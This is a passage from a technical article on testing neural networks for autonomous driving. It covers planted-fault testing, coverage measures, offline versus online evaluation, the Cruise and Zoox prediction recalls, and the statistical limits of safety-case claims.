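Their own figures are inconsistent, though. In a separate comparison, the relations caught 43.6% of 100 randomly chosen faults from one tool and 35.1% of 100 from the other. They also report that the detection rate fell as they added more faults at random, which should happen only by chance. *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* (2021) reports rates of 8% to 34% for single relations on the same kind of classifier. The true rate for the full set may therefore be well above 14.8%, but a team shouldn't count on 79%.

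Tests that measure accuracy cannot catch every planted fault. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* describes an experiment on classic learning programs in which between 8% and 40% of the faulty versions showed no statistically significant difference in performance from the original.

#### Faults in deep networks

Testers can plant faults in a deep neural network by changing more than its code. The tool DeepCrime, for example, changes the training data, the learning rate and other settings before training. According to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), its 24 types of change come from 793 real faults. But DeepCrime makes only one change at a time, while real faults can combine several.

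Training is random, so a faulty network may do worse than the original by chance. DeepCrime therefore compares several training runs of each. If the original's accuracy ranges from 97.8% to 98.4% and the faulty version's from 97.7% to 98.3%, the tests haven't caught the fault. *MuFF* (2025), which uses the same definition, explains that the score leaves out faults that even the training data can't reveal. A score of 100% therefore means that the tests caught every fault the training data could reveal, which may be far fewer than were planted.

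*MarMot* (2023) used DeepCrime's faults to evaluate five metamorphic relations. Its program checks the relations while a vehicle is driving and raises an alarm when the difference between the two outputs is more than 10% above the largest difference in a set of normal drives. The experiments used a small rover that follows coloured tape in a laboratory, and the steering network DAVE-2 in a simulator. The table gives the share of departures from the track that each relation detected in advance, and the share of normal drives in which it raised an alarm.

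| Relation | Rover, planted faults | DAVE-2, planted faults | DAVE-2, bad weather or changing daylight | DAVE-2, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darken the image | 83% | 64% | 34% | 10% |
| Change the contrast | 77% | 88% | 17% | 20% |
| Add noise | 83% | 64% | 34% | 0% |
| Blur the image | 83% | 51% | 0% | 10% |
| Mirror the image | 100% | 43% | 54% | 20% |

Mirroring caught every departure by the rover's faulty networks but did worst on those of DAVE-2, so a team can't choose its relations from somebody else's results. The planted faults were also easier to detect than bad weather in most cases. For the rover, *MarMot* suggests that this is partly because the planted faults left more time for detection. The faulty networks drove for 20 to 40 seconds on average before leaving the track, while image disturbances often sent the rover off within seconds.

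The detection rates cover only drives that ended in a departure, so they don't measure how well the relations detect a fault that has not yet caused one. The false-alarm rates are even rougher. A single alarm counts as 10%, so they must be based on about ten drives.

The paper also reports that 99% of the contrast relation's alarms for planted faults were real. This share is high because the data contained 180 departures and only about ten normal drives. If 10 in 10,000 drives ended in a departure, the same relation would raise about 9 real alarms and 2,000 false ones.

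A tester can reduce missed faults by tightening the tolerance, but this can cause more false alarms. In *NOETHER* (2026), which derives relations from mathematical properties of a network, tightening the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.00001 caught more planted faults but raised more false alarms on the undamaged network. In a pilot with DeepCrime's kinds of fault, NOETHER's relations caught two out of five faults, while two other sets of relations caught none. With only five faults, the true detection rate could be between about 5% and 85%. The network was also unrelated to driving.

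A team could check its tests for a path predictor by planting the faults it fears most and then running the tests as usual. It might leave the hidden state uncleared between tracks, shift the map by a metre, or erase a road user's history whenever its class changes. If every test still passes, the team has learned that its tests miss these faults before a real one gets through.

### What coverage measures

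Planted faults show whether tests catch particular mistakes, but not which parts of a network the tests have never exercised. Developers of ordinary software look for such gaps by measuring how much of the code their tests run. This measure doesn't help with a convolutional network, because processing a single photograph runs practically all of its code.

Pei and colleagues therefore proposed neuron coverage along with DeepXplore:

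neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test / all neurons.

Suppose daylight photographs activate 700 of a network's 1,000 neurons. If night photographs activate another 50, neuron coverage rises from 70% to 75%, which suggests that the night photographs tested something new. In Pei and colleagues' experiment, the 10,000 standard MNIST test images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three digit classifiers at an activation threshold of 0.75. A lower threshold would have given higher figures for the same images.

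Later measures record each neuron's output in more detail. One of them, described in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), divides the range of outputs seen in training into sections. If a neuron's output ran from 0 to 10 in training and the range is split into five equal sections, tests that produce 1, 3 and 3.5 cover two of the five.

#### Coverage over time

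A recurrent network needs a different coverage measure because the order of its internal states matters. *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) proposes three measures for LSTMs and implements them in the tool testRNN. The network's state at each step is summarised by a few numbers, such as the average value of the forget gate, which sets how much old memory to keep.

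Boundary coverage measures whether the tests push these numbers close to the highest and lowest values seen in training. For a path predictor, that could require at least one track where the network keeps nearly all its memory and another where it discards nearly all of it.

Step-wise coverage asks whether the tests cause large changes from one step to the next. For the LSTM's output, the measure adds up the positive entries and the negative entries separately and then computes

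change = |positive sum now − positive sum before| + |negative sum now − negative sum before|.

If the positive sum goes from 2 to 3.5 and the negative sum from −1 to −1.5, the total change is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. If changes in training ranged from 0 to 2.5, the score is 2 / 2.5 = 0.8, which is above a threshold of 0.7, so the step counts as covered. A sudden change of class in the middle of a track might well cause a change this large.

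Temporal coverage measures the share of possible longer patterns that the tests produce. It cuts the curve of one summary number into segments, averages each segment and replaces the average with a letter, for example a for low, b for medium and c for high. With 50 past observations and five segments, each letter stands for one second, and there are 3⁵ = 243 possible patterns. A track that gives "ccaac" covers one of them. Many of the 243 may never occur in traffic, so even excellent tests may cover far less than 100%.

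Huang and colleagues wanted diverse, natural tests that would reveal different kinds of defects that could matter in use. They report that testRNN found more varied adversarial inputs than methods that only attack the network. Their examples include handwritten digits and film reviews, but not road users' paths.

#### Why high coverage doesn't mean thorough testing

Coverage does not measure whether the outputs were right. A classifier that mistakes every cargo bike for a motorcycle can reach full neuron coverage on tests that include no cargo bikes, because other images activate the same neurons.

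The 19 empirical studies reviewed in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) give mostly discouraging results on whether higher coverage goes along with finding more errors. Li and colleagues (a different team from the one behind DTP-Attack) found no significant correlation between coverage based on neuron outputs and the share of natural images that a network misclassified. They attributed the apparent success of high-coverage tests to the tools' use of adversarial methods to generate them. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) describes the same pattern, with a positive correlation only when the tests include adversarial inputs.

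The most relevant study for metamorphic testing, by Zhou and colleagues, compared coverage with the share of relations violated. Guo and colleagues report that some coverage measures correlated with violations, but the correlations changed with the number of tests, the relation and the dataset.

Surprise coverage, which measures how much of the range of surprise scores the tests span, has done better than measures based on neuron outputs. When Yan and colleagues compared test sets of equal size, surprise coverage rose with the share of adversarial inputs, while the neuron-output measures did not. Equal size matters because adding any tests tends to raise both coverage and the number of errors found.

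Coverage-guided searches have had mixed results. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) cites an experiment by Harel-Canada and colleagues in which considering neuron coverage led to fewer failing inputs. A replication study by Yang, Shi and colleagues, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), confirmed that coverage-guided searches find fewer defects than searches that follow the gradient. But retraining on the gradient search's results did not repair the defects that the coverage-guided search had found. The two searches seem to find different failures, which is a reason to keep some coverage-guided tests.

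Newer measures can have more basic problems. Neural Coverage (NLC) measures how widely neuron outputs vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that its value can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set still contains both original tests.

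NLC's developers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In the example, running 5 and −5 first gives 62.5, and running 10 and −10 first gives 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, order alone reduced the value by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't tell from its value when to stop.

A more useful kind of coverage for driving measures which combinations of operating conditions the tests include. A gap such as "no small signs at night" is easier to act on than a list of inactive neurons. Three kinds of weather, three light levels and three sign sizes give 27 combinations, but nine well-chosen ones include every pair of settings. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) apply this idea to a stop-sign recogniser. They look for missing combinations, add images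 of them and check whether the error rate rises.

### When the network drives the car

The tests described so far are offline, meaning that the component receives prepared inputs and its outputs don't affect later ones. In online testing, the component is part of a real or simulated vehicle, so a wrong output changes the next input.

Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) compared offline and online testing on three steering networks in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*. Autumn uses only a convolutional network, while Chauffeur and Komanda also contain LSTMs. The researchers created 90 simulated scenarios that cover every pair of settings for 32 properties of the road, weather, traffic and surroundings.

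In the offline test, the simulator produced the images and the correct steering angles, and a network passed if its average error was below 2.5 degrees. In the online test, the network steered the simulated car and passed if the car stayed within about 1 m of the lane's centre. The two limits are meant to match, because a car that is 2.5 degrees off course at 30 km/h moves about 1 m sideways in 2.7 seconds.

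| | Autumn | Chauffeur | Komanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed both tests | 13 | 18 | 13 |
| Failed only offline | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Failed only online | 40 | 57 | 53 |
| Failed both tests | 36 | 15 | 23 |

The two tests disagreed in 46% to 63% of the scenarios, depending on the network. In nearly all of these, the network passed offline but failed online. As a predictor of whether the car stays in its lane, the offline test has a missed-fault rate of 53% for Autumn, 79% for Chauffeur and 70% for Komanda. Each network failed online in at least three quarters of the scenarios it had passed offline. The two cases in which a network failed only offline were close to the limit, and Haq and colleagues found that the car would have drifted further if the road had been longer.

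The main reason is that small errors add up. In one scenario, the steering error stayed below 1 degree on every image, but the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the centre of the lane. By the conversion above, a constant error of 1 degree moves a car about 15 cm sideways per second at 30 km/h, or 1.5 m in ten seconds. The average error also ignores direction. Errors of 1 degree that alternate between left and right largely cancel out on the road but give the same average as errors that always go left.

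Simulated images may have contributed to the failures. Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated sequences with real ones that required similar steering. For Autumn and Komanda, the average error on the two versions differed by less than 2.5 degrees in over 95% of the pairs. For Chauffeur, the difference was that small in only 66% of the pairs, and in all the others the error was larger on the simulated images. Some of Chauffeur's failures in simulation may therefore not occur on real roads.

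An online test takes up to 20 or 30 minutes per scenario, so it would help to know when the offline test is enough. Haq and colleagues ran more than 700 scenarios, about 350 hours of simulation, to find conditions under which the two tests agree. Their best rule predicted agreement correctly only 71% of the time. For Autumn, a curved road predicted disagreement 95% of the time.

Unlike the output of a network that steers the car directly, a classifier's or path predictor's error passes through a tracker and a planner before it can affect the car, so many component errors will cause no vehicle failure. The car can also drive badly when every forecast is within its tolerance, because the planner can repeatedly brake and accelerate in response to small changes in the forecasts. An online test of a path predictor also needs other road users who respond to the car instead of replaying recordings.

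### Two recalls over wrong forecasts

On March 23, 2023, a prediction error led a driverless Cruise car to run into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The car had detected both halves of the bus, but the rear half then blocked its view of the front half. Its software predicted the rear half's movement from the predicted movement of the hidden front half, and the car braked too late when the bus slowed. Cruise recalled the software in 300 cars.

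In May 2025, Zoox recalled the software in 270 robotaxis after an April collision in Las Vegas. The robotaxi had predicted that a car approaching the road from a driveway would keep going, but the car stopped.

A metamorphic test could have exposed the Cruise fault. The tester would take a recording of an articulated bus braking with both halves visible, hide the front half, and require the forecast for the rear half to keep following its observed motion. Comparing forecasts with recordings would also have worked, but only if the recordings included articulated buses partly hidden in this way. A search that shifts a vehicle's past positions by a few centimetres would probably have missed the fault, because it never removes half a vehicle. Checks of speed and acceleration would have passed the forecast, because it is plausible for a bus to keep driving.

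The Zoox case is less clear. A tester could make the approaching car brake harder and check that its predicted path does not extend further into the road. This would catch a predictor that gives too little weight to braking. But if the car showed no sign of stopping until after the forecast, it may have been reasonable to predict that it would drive on, and the fault would lie in relying too heavily on that prediction. To check whether the prediction was reasonable, the tester would need to compare the predictor's probability of stopping with how often cars stop in many recordings at driveways.

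Such tests are easy to design after a crash. Both companies can still use the old faults to check their current tests, by running them on the faulty software. Tests that miss the faults need more work. Unlike faults planted by a tool, these are known to have caused collisions.

### What a safety case may claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. ISO 21448, an international standard, covers hazards that arise when a driving system works as designed but is not capable enough, for example when it fails to recognise a pedestrian. According to Sahu and Carlan, the 2022 edition requires training and test data to approximate the real world well but gives no practical guidance on collecting them.

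ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and calls for an assurance argument supported by evidence from data, testing and operation. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a technical report from 2020, describes metamorphic testing, neuron coverage and comparisons between systems as ways to test AI. It offers guidance but sets no pass mark, so developers still have to justify the conclusions they draw from a result.

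The clearest numerical claim comes from random tests. Suppose a classifier passes 3,000 independent tests drawn at random from its operating conditions. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of passing all of them would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If a system passes all 3,000 tests, the team can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 0.1%. In general, the upper limit after n tests with no failures is about 3/n. One failure in 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

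This claim depends on several conditions:

- The tests must be independent. At 30 frames a second, 3,000 consecutive frames cover only 100 seconds of one drive, and a classifier that gets the first frame right will probably get the next one right too.
- The limit applies only to the mixture of conditions in the tests. If 30 of the 3,000 images show night scenes, passing those 30 limits the failure rate at night to only about 9.5%.
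- The test has to notice failures. If it catches 80% of them, 3,000 passes support a limit of about 0.125%, and if nobody knows its missed-fault rate, they support no limit on the component's failures at all.

For a classifier that should fail on at most one frame in 10 million, the same calculation requires about 30 million independent tests without a failure. Metamorphic testing makes it practical to run that many tests, but the results only bound how often the classifier violates the tested relations, not how often its output is wrong.

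For a path predictor, the team first has to define a failure that doesn't depend on which of several reasonable paths the road user took. For example, it could count a forecast as a failure if it gave less than 1% probability to the manoeuvre that followed. Manoeuvres with a probability of 0.5% sometimes happen, so even a perfect predictor would sometimes fail this test, and the acceptable failure rate can't be zero.

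An adversarial search cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, because it selects inputs that are likely to fail. Tests chosen to raise coverage have the same limitation, as do the additional images that Sahu and Carlan collect because a recogniser may do badly on them. If an adversarial search finds no failures, the team can state that in the safety case, along with which search it ran, for how long and within which bound. For path predictors, the team should also state how it dealt with recorded futures that no longer fit the altered tracks.

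Huang and colleagues distinguish debug testing, which looks for as many failures as possible, from operational testing, which represents typical use. Only operational testing can give confidence in a system's reliability. A project needs debug testing first, then operational testing, and should keep the data for each separate. Once developers have used a failure to retrain a network, passing the same test again is weak evidence. The earlier network's passes don't count for the retrained one, so the count has to restart from zero, on random tests that the developers haven't seen.
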